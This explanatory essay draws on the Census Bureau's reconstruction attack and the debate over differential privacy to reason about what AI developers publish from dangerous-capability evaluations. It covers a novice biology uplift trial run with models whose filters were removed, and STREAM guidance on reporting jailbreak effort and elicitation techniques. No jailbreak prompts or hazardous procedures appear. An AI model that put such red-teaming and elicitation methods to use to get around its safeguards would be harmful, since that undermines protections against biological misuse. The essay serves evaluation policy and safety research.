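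Muralidhar and Ruggles also object to how the Bureau counted matches. If ten white, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live in one block, their rebuilt records are identical, so the Bureau's method pairs them with ten names arbitrarily. It then "confirms" every pairing, because the age, sex, race and ethnicity are right and the code that identifies each woman came from the intruder's own list. Muralidhar and Ruggles call this circular. They calculate that just 17.4% of people are the only person in their block with their sex and age group, so most of the Bureau's matches could not have identified anyone.

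Abowd and colleagues, using more precise ages, put the share of unique people at 44%. That is still far below the 97% for whom the intruder found a match, so the objection to the national count of "confirmed" reidentifications stands, though it does not hold against the result for the 3.4 million. Each of them is unique in their block, so their matches were not arbitrary pairings, and the intruder's list did not include the race and ethnicity that the Bureau checked. They make up about 1.2% of the people in the test, well within the critics' own figure of 17.4%.

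Critics also object that nobody has documented a real reidentification from the census tables. The 2025 paper doesn't change that, because it is a simulation. The absence of known cases is some comfort, though an intruder would have little reason to announce a success. In a reply to a commentator, Ruggles quotes Abowd's superior, who said that an outside attacker "has no means of confirming" the matches. The check for a single solution partly answers this, but it confirms only what is in the swapped file. To learn how often that file is right about real people, an intruder would need something like a small survey, or the success rates that the Bureau has now published.

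Ruggles and Van Riper add that race, age and sex are not very secret, and that no intruder would go to such trouble to learn them. Abowd and colleagues say they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration, and that people might care more about whether the tables reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or an older person living alone. But they did not rebuild households, and these more alarming examples remain unproven until someone does. Muralidhar and Ruggles point out that the tables on family relationships are much less detailed, so many different solutions might fit them.

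### What the Bureau kept to itself

The Bureau announced in September 2017 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. According to Ruggles and Van Riper, it documented its attack only in tweets and presentation slides before April 2021. A lawsuit led to a fuller description. By then the Bureau had collected the 2020 answers, and it was too late for outsiders to test the claim that justified the change before the decision was settled.

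Some secrecy is defensible, because anyone can still download the 2010 tables and publishing an attack shows people how to exploit them. But the critics most needed to know what percentage of guesses would have been right. The Bureau could probably have published that figure at the start, since it reveals nothing about any individual.

The Bureau has since been much more open. The code for the 2025 paper is public, along with everything else needed to rebuild all 308,745,538 records from the tables. Bureau policy also allowed the journal's editor and referees to check the calculations on the confidential answers, so outsiders could verify the work without the Bureau publishing those answers.

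### Attacking a draft model report

An AI developer can run a similar test cheaply. Suppose it wants to publish one question from a virology test with the virus's name removed. It asks ten biologists to read the draft and name the virus, and eight succeed. As a baseline, it asks ten other biologists to name the virus using only what is already public. If seven of them succeed, the draft adds almost nothing, but if only one does, the draft reveals the virus even without its name.

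The developer should look at the worst case as well as the average. Reviewers who recover only 2 of 50 withheld details, or 4%, may have recovered the two most dangerous. In the census, the national average hid a serious failure that affected about one person in a hundred. The people who play the intruder should likewise include those most likely to succeed, such as specialists who know the test's subject and have read the developer's earlier reports.

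Outsiders should check the result, because the staff who wrote a report have an interest in finding it safe to publish, just as the Bureau had an interest in finding its old tables unsafe. The outsiders need to see how the test worked and what its baseline was. If some details are too hazardous to circulate, a few trusted reviewers can examine them under supervision, as the census paper's referees could.

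### A trial with novices

The same rules apply to tests of the model itself. By 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests, but those results didn't show whether the models could help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured this against a baseline in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, both groups worked without human guidance on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

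Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks at the core of the process. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The internet group was essential to interpreting the trial. On one task, growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Without the internet group for comparison, the 68.8% figure could have made an alarming headline about novices and AI.

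So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The AI group did get further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The choice of task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested work done entirely on a computer and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

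Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A persistent intruder who was good at using these models might have got more help from them.

Outsiders have since checked the trial and revised its interpretation. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for one task. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped the rest. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Some of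 the failures came from bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

The trial is therefore weak evidence about current models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published reflections by one of the trial's authors, who notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. This one cost $1.9 million. Its results for novices without AI should stay useful longer than its results for novices with it, because later trials can compare newer models with the same baseline.

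## Setting the level of protection: the 2020 census and the 2026 ban on noise

The Census Bureau concluded from its attack on the 2010 tables that it needed stronger protection, but the attack did not show how strong. The Bureau announced in 2017 that it would add noise to the 2020 census, and decided how much in June 2021. In 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise altogether.

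### From the nation down to the block

The 2020 system is called TopDown because it starts with the whole country and works down through states, counties, tracts and groups of blocks to single blocks. Its first product was the redistricting file, which states use to draw electoral districts. The Bureau made it roughly as follows:

1. For every area at every level, it counted people by race, ethnicity, type of housing and whether they were old enough to vote, which gives 2,016 possible combinations. It added random noise to these counts and to some simpler totals.
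2. It looked for a national table that was as close as possible to the noisy national counts but contained only whole numbers, none of them negative.
3. It divided that table among the states, again staying close to the noisy counts, so that the states added up to the nation. It then divided each state among its counties, and so on down to the blocks.
4. It turned the block tables into artificial records and computed the published figures from those.

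The Bureau kept each state's total population exact, because those totals decide how many seats a state gets in the House of Representatives. Below the state level, no population count was exact. (The number of homes in each block was, and so was the number of institutions such as prisons and dormitories.)

The adjustment in steps 2 and 3 makes the figures look sensible but biases them. Suppose an area has 100 Hispanic residents, all in one of its eleven blocks. The noise adds 3 to five of the empty blocks, subtracts 3 from the other five, and leaves the count of 100 unchanged, so the total is still right. But a block can't have −3 residents, so the system raises the five negative counts to zero, which makes the total 115. To get back to 100 with the smallest changes (measured by their squares), it subtracts 2.5 from each of the six positive counts. Five empty blocks now have half a Hispanic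 resident each, and the full block has 97.5. After rounding, the published table might show 98 in the full block and one in each of two empty blocks.

Noise alone would make counts too high as often as too low. After the adjustment, very small counts tend to be too high and large ones too low, so averaging over many similar blocks doesn't remove the error.

### How epsilon rose from 4 to 17

Before the Bureau chose the final epsilon, it ran the 2010 census data through TopDown and published the results as demonstration files, which users could compare with the 2010 tables they already had.

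| Release | ε for people | ε for housing units |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration file, October 2019 | 4 | 2 |
| Three more files, 2020 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Two files for comparison, April 2021 | 4 and 10.3 | 0.5 and 1.9 |
| Final redistricting settings, June 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 |

During 2020 the Bureau improved the software but kept epsilon for people at 4, so that any gain in accuracy had to come from the software. The gains weren't enough. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), many users feared that the redistricting figures would be unusable. The Bureau then set a target that, in areas of at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within 5 percentage points of the true share at least 95% of the time. It raised epsilon to meet that target, and again after users commented on the April files.

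The two final values add up to 19.61, which is the epsilon for the redistricting file only. People often quote it as the epsilon of the 2020 census, but the total for the whole census is higher because the Bureau later published more detailed tables on age, households and small ethnic groups, which had their own budgets.

### Whether a factor of 28 million matters

With an epsilon of 17.14, one person's record can make a result up to e^17.14 (about 28 million) times as likely, with a tiny probability that this limit fails. Critics concluded that the guarantee was empty. If an intruder thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a neighbour belongs to a particular ethnic group, multiplying those odds by 28 million makes them about 28 to 1 in favour.

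Defenders reply that 28 million is a worst case that almost never happens. The Bureau used bell-shaped noise and measured its budget in a second unit, rho, which was 2.56 for the file on people. With such noise, the factor by which the intruder's odds change varies randomly, and rho is the upper limit on the average of its logarithm. So even an intruder who knew the record of everyone else in the country would typically improve their odds by a factor of about e^2.56, or 13, and would reach 28 million less than once in a billion attempts.

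A real intruder knows far less than that. The Bureau allocated only about 4% of its rho to block-level counts and more than a third to state-level counts. Someone who knows the other people in a block but not the rest of the state can make little use of the state counts, and the block-level share of the budget corresponds to a typical factor of only about 1.1.

The defenders are right that the 28 million figure greatly exaggerates the danger. But their reply depends on assumptions about what the intruder knows and how lucky the intruder is, and differential privacy had appealed to the Bureau partly because it requires no assumptions about the intruder's knowledge. A factor of 13 isn't negligible, since it turns odds of 1 in 10 into better than even. The repeated attack on the 2010 data is stronger evidence that the system protects people at these settings. In that attack, the intruder did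 hardly better than proportional guessing against the people most at risk.

### How accurate the figures were

Kenny and colleagues tested the April 2021 files in a paper on redistricting published that year. They used a computer to draw many realistic electoral maps from the noisy figures and compared them with maps drawn from the original 2010 figures. The noisy figures undercounted precincts (the smallest voting areas) with a mix of races or of Democrats and Republicans. This pattern differs from the simple bias towards small counts, possibly because the Bureau had tuned the system to get each area's largest group right. Districts with equal populations in the noisy figures could also be unequal in the original ones, which would probably break the courts' rule that each vote should carry the same weight. Yet the noise did little to stop anyone predicting a person's race from their name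 and address.

That last result is less serious than it sounds, because much of the prediction relies on general facts about surnames and neighbourhoods. The accuracy results mattered, but they applied to a version with much more noise than the final one.

In 2024 Kenny and colleagues published a second evaluation, comparing TopDown with the swapping used in earlier censuses. They used two independent TopDown runs on the 2010 data and the noisy counts from before the adjustment. The two methods were about equally accurate. Their errors were generally no larger than other census errors, such as missing people or counting them twice, but could be substantial in places with few residents.

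In August 2021 a group of researchers that included Dwork asked the Bureau to publish those noisy counts alongside the redistricting file. Statisticians can allow for the errors in the counts because the errors have a known size and no bias. Releasing the counts doesn't weaken privacy any further, because the guarantee already covers them. The Bureau published them in 2023, after a political scientist sued for them. Kenny and colleagues then found them too noisy to use without careful modelling, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people. The adjustment that biases the figures also makes them much less noisy, and most users are probably better off with the adjusted figures.

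The Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes how a staff working group compared ten methods for 2030, including suppression, two kinds of rounding and three kinds of swapping. The group judged them against seven principles, including transparency, feasibility and the ability to track risk as releases accumulate, and chose noise with a formal guarantee for block populations. The result isn't surprising, because the same group had written the principles, and one of them, tracking cumulative risk, is what differential privacy does best. Still, the Bureau had considered and rejected both rounding and suppression for this purpose before the Department of Commerce required them.

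Ruggles, one of the Bureau's most persistent critics, told The Center Square, a news service, that the 2020 figures were "virtually unaffected" because the Bureau had added so little noise. His complaint is very different from the one that led to the ban.

### One lawsuit too early and another too late

Alabama sued in March 2021 to keep noise out of the redistricting file, with the support of 16 other states. *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data*, from CCF, a health-policy centre at Georgetown University, recounts that a court rejected the state's request in June. The final figures didn't exist yet, so any harm was still speculative. Alabama dropped the case, the Bureau released the file in August, and states used it to draw their districts.

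The next challenge came from America First Legal, a group co-founded by Stephen Miller, now President Trump's deputy chief of staff for policy. In September 2025 it sued on behalf of Florida Republicans, alleging that Florida had been deprived of seats in Congress by noise and by the Bureau's practice of estimating how many people lived in institutions that hadn't responded. The claim about noise could not be right, because the state totals that decide the seats had no noise added. A court dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late, according to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*. Two weeks later they filed a new complaint without the claim about noise.

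The remaining dispute is about imputation, which means filling in people whom the Bureau could not count directly. In its appeal, America First Legal's *Jurisdictional Statement* (2026) argues that the Bureau added at least 10.9 million people this way, or 3.4% of the population, and that Florida missed another seat by 171,561 people. The court dismissed this version too in July, ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing and had in any case sued too late. A dissenting judge called the result "a legal and temporal trap", because people can't prove harm before the figures come out, but if they wait, courts may be unable to help them.

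In October the federal government, which had by then banned noise, asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The Court's docket for *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick* (2026) shows that the justices were due to discuss the case on 13 November and lists no decision as of 28 November. Their decision won't settle whether the Bureau may add noise, because neither the court in Alabama nor the one in Florida ruled on that question and the plaintiffs no longer raise it.

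### The order of 4 June 2026

The Department of Commerce banned all use of noise at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis through Department Administrative Order 216-26. The order makes coarsening the preferred method of disclosure limitation for every statistical product. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or when coarsening would "substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of the product.

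The order doesn't relax the duty of confidentiality, and under a clause near the end it can't be read as overriding a law. The Bureau therefore has to withhold some or all of any table that neither rounding nor grouping can protect.

The order took effect immediately and without public comment, according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026). Until then, the agencies had mostly chosen their own methods for each product (Mather 2026). North Carolina's budget office, OSBM (2026), complained that the Department had not identified which products the order covered.

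The Census Bureau answered some of these questions in August. The order bans noise only in new official products, so the 2020 census stands as published. Outside researchers in the secure data centres may still use noise. Bureau employees may also use it in journal articles and working papers, as long as they state that the views are their own.

### Accuracy, trust and citizenship

The Department says its primary objective is accuracy. Its spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its figures, but did not reply when NPR asked for examples. The argument has some force even without examples. A table that shows 98 Hispanic residents in a block that has 100 is wrong, whereas a rounded figure is accurate to its stated precision, and anyone can understand what the agency did to it.

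But a true figure, such as a rounded count, can be less informative than a slightly false one. Rounding a count to the nearest 100 moves it by 25 on average and by as much as 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 moves it by about 4 on average and rarely by more than 15. For this reason, the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) disputes that the order will make data more accurate. The Department could reasonably decide that accuracy matters more than it used to, but that wouldn't by itself justify banning noise.

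The Center for Renewing America had campaigned against noise for longer and in stronger terms. Russell Vought, who now directs the White House budget office, founded the policy group. One of its fellows wrote in April 2026 that the government "took real communities and replaced them with statistical fiction" and then had states draw maps from it. Georgetown CCF describes the group's plan to republish the 2020 results without noise or noncitizens.

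Some of the critics' factual claims are wrong. America First Legal and its allies argued that noise favoured urban, Democratic areas. The National Conference of State Legislatures found that it tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones, as expected from an adjustment that raises small numbers. Critics have also blamed the Biden administration, but the Bureau committed to differential privacy during Trump's first term.

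The group's argument about citizenship is harder to dismiss as a mistake. In its explainer on the 2020 census, the group complains that even with a citizenship question "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" while the Bureau uses differential privacy. Dwork and the other signatories quote the explainer and answer that the law requires the Bureau to hide an individual's status. The group may have meant only that block-level counts of citizens would be unreliable. But if it meant the sentence literally, it was presenting a breach of Title 13 as a benefit of removing the noise.

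People need to trust the published figures, and they also need to trust that nobody will trace their answers back to them. The Department has talked mostly about trust in the figures. Georgetown CCF reports that a Commerce employee said some people fear they will be "rounded up" if they answer. If these people stop answering, the census will become less accurate, and no method of publication can correct that.

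### What the Bureau expects to lose

At a statistics conference in August 2026, Bureau officials conceded that they would no longer be able to publish some data they had always released, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, which draws on notes taken by audience members. The officials denied that the policy had a political aim. One pointed out that small groups are the hardest to protect and have also been "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance", which fairly describes how noise affected them in 2020.

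Most of the Bureau's leading economic indicators already rely on suppression and won't change under the ban. The Quarterly Financial Report will go back to suppression. The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise for County Business Patterns, which counts firms and their employees by industry and place. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because the Bureau's agreements with the states that supply the data require it.

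The first visible disruption was to the American Community Survey, the large household survey used to produce many local statistics. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet give a release date for the survey's 2025 one-year estimates because it was still working out how to comply. A month later, more than 100 businesses, local bodies and non-profit groups asked the Commerce Secretary to postpone the order, according to The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick* (2026).

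Rural areas could lose the most published data. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 residents, and the Association of Public Data Users warns that even county figures may be hard to publish for counties this small. Local officials could apply to use the full records in a secure data centre, but many rural governments have neither a centre nearby nor staff to send.

For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish a demonstration file in mid-2027. Abowd, who led the adoption of noise, expects coarsening to remove so much detail that most political mapmakers would find the redistricting data unusable. The last noise-free redistricting file, from 1980, had less geographic detail than later ones, had much less on race and ethnicity, and didn't separate adults from children.

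The Bureau may also stop collecting some of the information. *Trump officials revive a bid to alter the U.S. census* (Wang, 2026) reports that the administration has proposed dropping the questions on race and ethnicity, for which it sees a "reduced need". Georgetown CCF says the Bureau's reasons for reconsidering those questions include privacy concerns and the lawsuits over noise. Noise had allowed the Bureau to publish detailed answers to those questions.

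Dwork and colleagues think the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both, and they accuse the Department of bypassing procedures the law requires. Desfontaines agrees about the consequences and adds that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the figures more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack. Most of the loudest objectors helped invent noise-based methods or work with them, but the Association of Public Data Users notes that the ban alarms even critics of the 2020 system. The order also rules out synthetic data, and Ruggles may like that part. In 2025 he called the Bureau's plan to replace the American Community Survey with fully synthetic data a bigger threat than differential privacy.

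A later administration could revoke the order, but to bring noise back it would have to change the system after its main test. The Bureau is due to test its final design in a 2028 rehearsal, and the next president takes office in January 2029, the year peak production is due to start.

### Choosing a disclosure rule for AI evaluations

An AI developer also needs a general rule for what it publishes, such as giving scores only as ranges and withholding the methods behind any alarming result. The Bureau and the Department both announced their rules before outsiders could examine the case for them. The Bureau then spent years answering critics who suspected it had decided first and looked for evidence later, and the Department left its agencies to work out what the order meant. A developer can avoid much of this by showing a draft to governments, independent evaluators and biosecurity specialists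 while it is still willing to change the rule.

The demonstration files are the part of the 2020 process most worth copying. They let users find problems in their own work, such as unequal districts, that the Bureau might never have looked for, and the final epsilon was more than four times the first. A developer could apply its draft rule to the report on an older model, give the shortened version to some government officials and the full version to others with the same clearance, and ask both groups what safeguards the model needs. If the groups disagree, the rule probably removes something important.

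The developer should also publish the rule and the error it introduces. If readers know that the developer rounds scores to the nearest 10 percentage points, they know that a reported 60% means something between 55% and 65%. Desfontaines observes, however, that the errors in the 2020 census were both larger than those in 2010 and much more transparent, which made them impossible to ignore. A developer that lists every redaction may likewise attract more criticism than a competitor that quietly leaves the same things out, and it should be ready to explain why its report is better.

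Who should have the authority to decide is harder to settle. The Data Foundation takes no position on whether the order should stand, but its explainer argues that the difference between a policy choice and a statistical one is central to the debate. How much accuracy to give up for confidentiality is a policy choice, and elected governments have a better claim to make it than statisticians do. Which method loses the least accuracy at a given level of protection is a technical question, and the answer varies from table to table. The Department decided both questions at once for every product of two agencies.

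In an AI company, the board or chief executive can properly decide how much hazard to accept. The people who run the tests are better placed to judge whether a range, a redaction or a harmless example meets that limit for a particular result. The company could put this division of responsibility in writing, along with who may change it and how much notice they must give. Otherwise a new executive could replace it suddenly, as the Department did.

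Even a well-designed rule can lose support. In the Bureau's own comparison, noise was the best way to protect block populations, and independent researchers found the 2020 figures about as accurate as figures protected by swapping. Noise still lost support, partly because people could see the errors but couldn't identify anyone it had protected. Withholding a detail about a dangerous capability has the same weakness, since an attack that doesn't happen leaves no evidence. A developer can partly make up for this by repeating its tests of what readers could work out from a draft, with and without the withheld details, and publishing the success rates.

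## Writing the public report of a dangerous-capability evaluation

A developer with a general disclosure rule still has to decide what to publish about each test. The most detailed guidance covers chemical and biological tests. The STREAM standard, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts, lists 28 items a model report should include. A report earns one point for covering an item fully and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. The score reflects how well the report describes a test, so a report on a bad test or a dangerous model can still get full marks.

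Most of these items would be of little use to an intruder. The hazard comes mainly from the details of the threat, the questions and their answers, and the techniques testers used on the model.

### The threat model and the questions

A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model and how. Under STREAM, a report should state the type of person, the kind of weapon and the abilities that person would need from AI. One of its examples is a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, for whom specialised laboratory technique is a major obstacle. Without a threat model, readers can't tell whether a score matters. An AI model that is good at fixing failed experiments could help that group a lot and a government laboratory hardly at all. An intruder gains almost nothing from an outline this general, but a full scenario that named the pathogen and listed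 the steps in order would be close to a plan.

Readers need the number of questions to judge how precise a score is. If the developer used only part of a longer test, they also need to know how it chose that part. The type of question can matter more, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) show with a virology test in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a version in which each question had one right answer, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model has to pick out every right answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement. OpenAI stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but readers had no warning that the format could have this effect. Knowing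 the number or type of questions doesn't help an intruder.

A sample question shows readers what the model has to do in a test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but included none of them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans. But a complete question could point an intruder to a promising topic, and its answer could confirm that the idea works. STREAM's example redacts the name of the pathogen and about 1,000 words of the answer, but readers can still see that the model has to produce a long laboratory procedure. Under STREAM, the report should also state whether the question is typical, so that readers can allow for an unusually easy one.

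### Grading

If a report doesn't explain the grading, readers can't tell a weak model from a faulty answer key. A key that rejects correct answers in different units, for example, makes a model look less capable than it is. Some AI graders are also biased toward models from their own family. STREAM therefore asks reports to state who wrote the key, who checked it, how often human graders agreed, and whether anyone compared an AI grader's marks with an expert's.

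The graders' qualifications and rate of agreement are no use to an intruder. The marking guide is more dangerous to publish, because for an open-ended question it may list the steps a correct procedure must contain. A developer can describe the guide without printing it, and STREAM accepts a shortened or redacted version.

### The model, its safeguards and its best performance

Readers need to know which version of the model the testers used, since an earlier version may be less capable than the one on sale. But naming the version also helps an intruder choose which model to try. The Frontier Model Forum advises against drawing attention to a model that is especially good at producing harmful information and has inadequate safeguards. It would still name a model that is already public, partly because outside security experts can then help fix the problem.

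The report should also give scores with the model's safeguards on and off. If a model refuses half the questions, its low score reflects its refusals rather than its knowledge. Switching the safeguards off doesn't always raise the score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that did better on two tests with its safeguards on, perhaps because training it not to refuse had also made it less capable.

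A developer can publish how much effort its testers put into getting around the safeguards without revealing which techniques worked, which is what an intruder would most like to know. In one of STREAM's invented examples, testers spent 240 hours developing techniques that included 47 different jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its rules).

Elicitation, drawing out a model's best performance, is the hardest item to settle. Testers may reword the questions, give the model tools or let it try several times. In another invented example, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also gets more time and the testers count the best of five answers. If experts averaged 62%, as they do elsewhere in the paper, the same model could look well below expert level or equal to it, so readers can't interpret any of these scores without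 knowing the method.

But a full account of the method also teaches readers how to get more out of the model. How much that would help an intruder depends on the technique. Better supporting software would help an intruder as much as a tester, whereas taking the best of five answers helps only someone who can tell which is best.

### Scores, people and conclusions

STREAM calls for the average score, often the highest score, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. The highest score matters because a single good answer could be enough to cause harm. It is hard to interpret without the number of runs, since a model tested fifty times is likely to have a higher best score than one tested five times. An intruder can learn from the scores roughly how useful the model might be, but could also find this out by trying the model.

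Readers need human scores to interpret the model's. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was roughly level on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. A developer that compares each model only with the last one can also miss a slow rise to a dangerous level. The report should include how much time the people had and what they earned for good answers, because poorly motivated experts make a model look more dangerous than it is. The Forum thinks publishing human scores probably adds little risk.

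Finally, the report has to state what the developer concluded and what results would have changed its mind. STREAM's example sets a limit of 60% before the test. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a higher score means only that the model needs more testing. If the developer doesn't publish its limit, readers can't tell whether it moved the limit after seeing the score. STREAM also calls for the report to state how long the safety team had to consider the results, whether anyone disagreed, and how much better the model might do within three to six months as people find new ways to use it. That forecast could encourage a patient intruder, but it also gives governments time to prepare.

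### How three reports compared with the standard

Reed and colleagues checked the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Some of STREAM's 28 items are alternatives, such as human or automated grading, which leaves 23 to compare. At least one report met 16 of these in part or in full, and eight in full. No single test met as many. OpenAI's best-described test met 11 of the 20 items that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

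Developers often left out details that their competitors had published. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, and the other two developers gave human scores but no confidence intervals, although leaving out either protects no one.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven items, which included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the overall conclusion. Developers may have withheld the first two for safety reasons, but Reed and colleagues gave credit for a sensitive detail if an independent body had vouched for it, so a cautious developer could still have earned those points.

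All three graders helped to write STREAM, and the developers had published their reports before the standard existed. The scores are therefore a fair description of what readers could find but a harsh measure of the developers' diligence. Two graders assessed most of the tests separately, and the companies could object before publication. The comparison covers only three reports from one season, so it provides little evidence about reports in 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

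### Three tiers

The Forum's members are AI developers, and its tiers, dated 18 March 2025, reflect their preliminary views on biological tests.

| Tier | Who receives the information | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everyone | The research question and field, general methods, the kind of people who took part, models tested, example tasks, how testers analysed the data, main findings and limitations. For public benchmarks, the full methods and results |
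| 2. Trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and elicitation techniques |
| 3. Private | The developer and, where appropriate, the evaluator or a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test questions |

A weakness can move out of the private tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

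The main disagreement was over elicitation. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish their techniques, but there wasn't enough agreement to put the techniques in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent or a general principle, such as the use of tools. STREAM asks for much more, including example prompts where possible and limits on the model's time. The Forum's version is safer, but readers can't tell from a figure like 240 hours whether the work was done well.

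The Forum would also keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or share them only within trusted networks. This seems too cautious as a general rule. Hong and colleagues published the methods of their trial with novices, and other researchers later corrected part of its interpretation.

### Omit, show and attest

Under STREAM, a report loses no points for omitting a hazardous detail if the developer shows the detail to an independent body and publishes that body's statement. This applies to any item the developer reasonably believes would be dangerous to publish, including items that STREAM doesn't mark as sensitive.

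This could resolve much of the dispute over elicitation, because an outside expert can judge the prompts without publishing them. But STREAM says little about what the statement should contain, and one that read only "we have seen the withheld material" would add almost nothing. In a useful statement, the body would name the material it reviewed, say how long it spent and what it checked, and give its own conclusion. For elicitation, it might report that two specialists spent a week trying to improve on the developer's methods and raised the score by three points.

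Readers also need reason to think that the evaluator could have written an unfavourable report. An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract is less convincing.

### When a short report gives away the result

The Forum says 8 of its 18 kinds of information may change tier depending on the result, and its footnotes allow the same for two more. But readers can then take a short report as bad news.

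Suppose one model in five crosses a danger threshold. Developers publish a short report for 90% of the models that cross it, and for 30% of the others because they are busy or want to protect trade secrets. Out of 100 models, 18 dangerous ones and 24 safe ones then have short reports. A reader who sees a short report can raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 43%. After a full report, the estimate falls to about 3%. An intruder can use the same calculation to choose which models to try.

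A developer that withholds a score because it is high reveals that it is high. A blank cell in a statistical table reveals less. In the earlier table of bakeries, breweries and dairies, the agency withheld the South's brewery revenue because only one firm earned it, and would have done so whatever the revenue was. Readers could guess from the blank that the South had few breweries, but not whether they earned a lot or a little.

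The agency also blanked three harmless figures to protect the dangerous one. A developer can do something similar by withholding the same kinds of detail from every report, including the reassuring ones. It would decide what to publish before the test and file the plan with an independent body. STREAM already recommends that developers register in advance how they will interpret their results. Reed and colleagues accept that this is difficult, because developers may want to weigh different kinds of evidence together. A publication plan is easier to settle beforehand, since nobody has to predict what the results will mean.

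In the example, short reports would then be equally common for dangerous and safe models, and a reader who saw one would still put the chance at 20%. But the developer has to decide whether the plan includes the score, and that choice must depend on the subject of the test, not its result. Including the score means making alarming ones public, but if the plan leaves it out, the developer can never reassure anyone by publishing a low one. For most tests the plan should probably include the score, since an intruder can learn much the same by trying the model. For a few subjects, where knowing that something is possible is itself a large part of the danger, the developer could leave out the score every time.

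Under the plan, a developer can't be more open about a reassuring result, as some of the Forum's experts want, without being equally open about an alarming one. An attestation can supply some of the missing evidence, but it must accompany every report. If developers asked for one only after alarming results, readers could infer from the attestation that the result was alarming.

Exceptions are a harder problem. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous, and that developers invoke an emergency clause for half of the dangerous models and 5% of the others. If a developer uses the clause, readers can infer a 71% chance that its model is dangerous, so a rarely used exception reveals more than the ordinary short reports did. The independent body could announce once a year how many exceptions it had approved across all developers, though with so few developers, people may still guess which ones used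 them.

### Two announcements in December 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose.

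Outsiders could still draw some useful conclusions. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a program won't remove them. They don't affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, so organisations can protect themselves by adopting those. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests others could too. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

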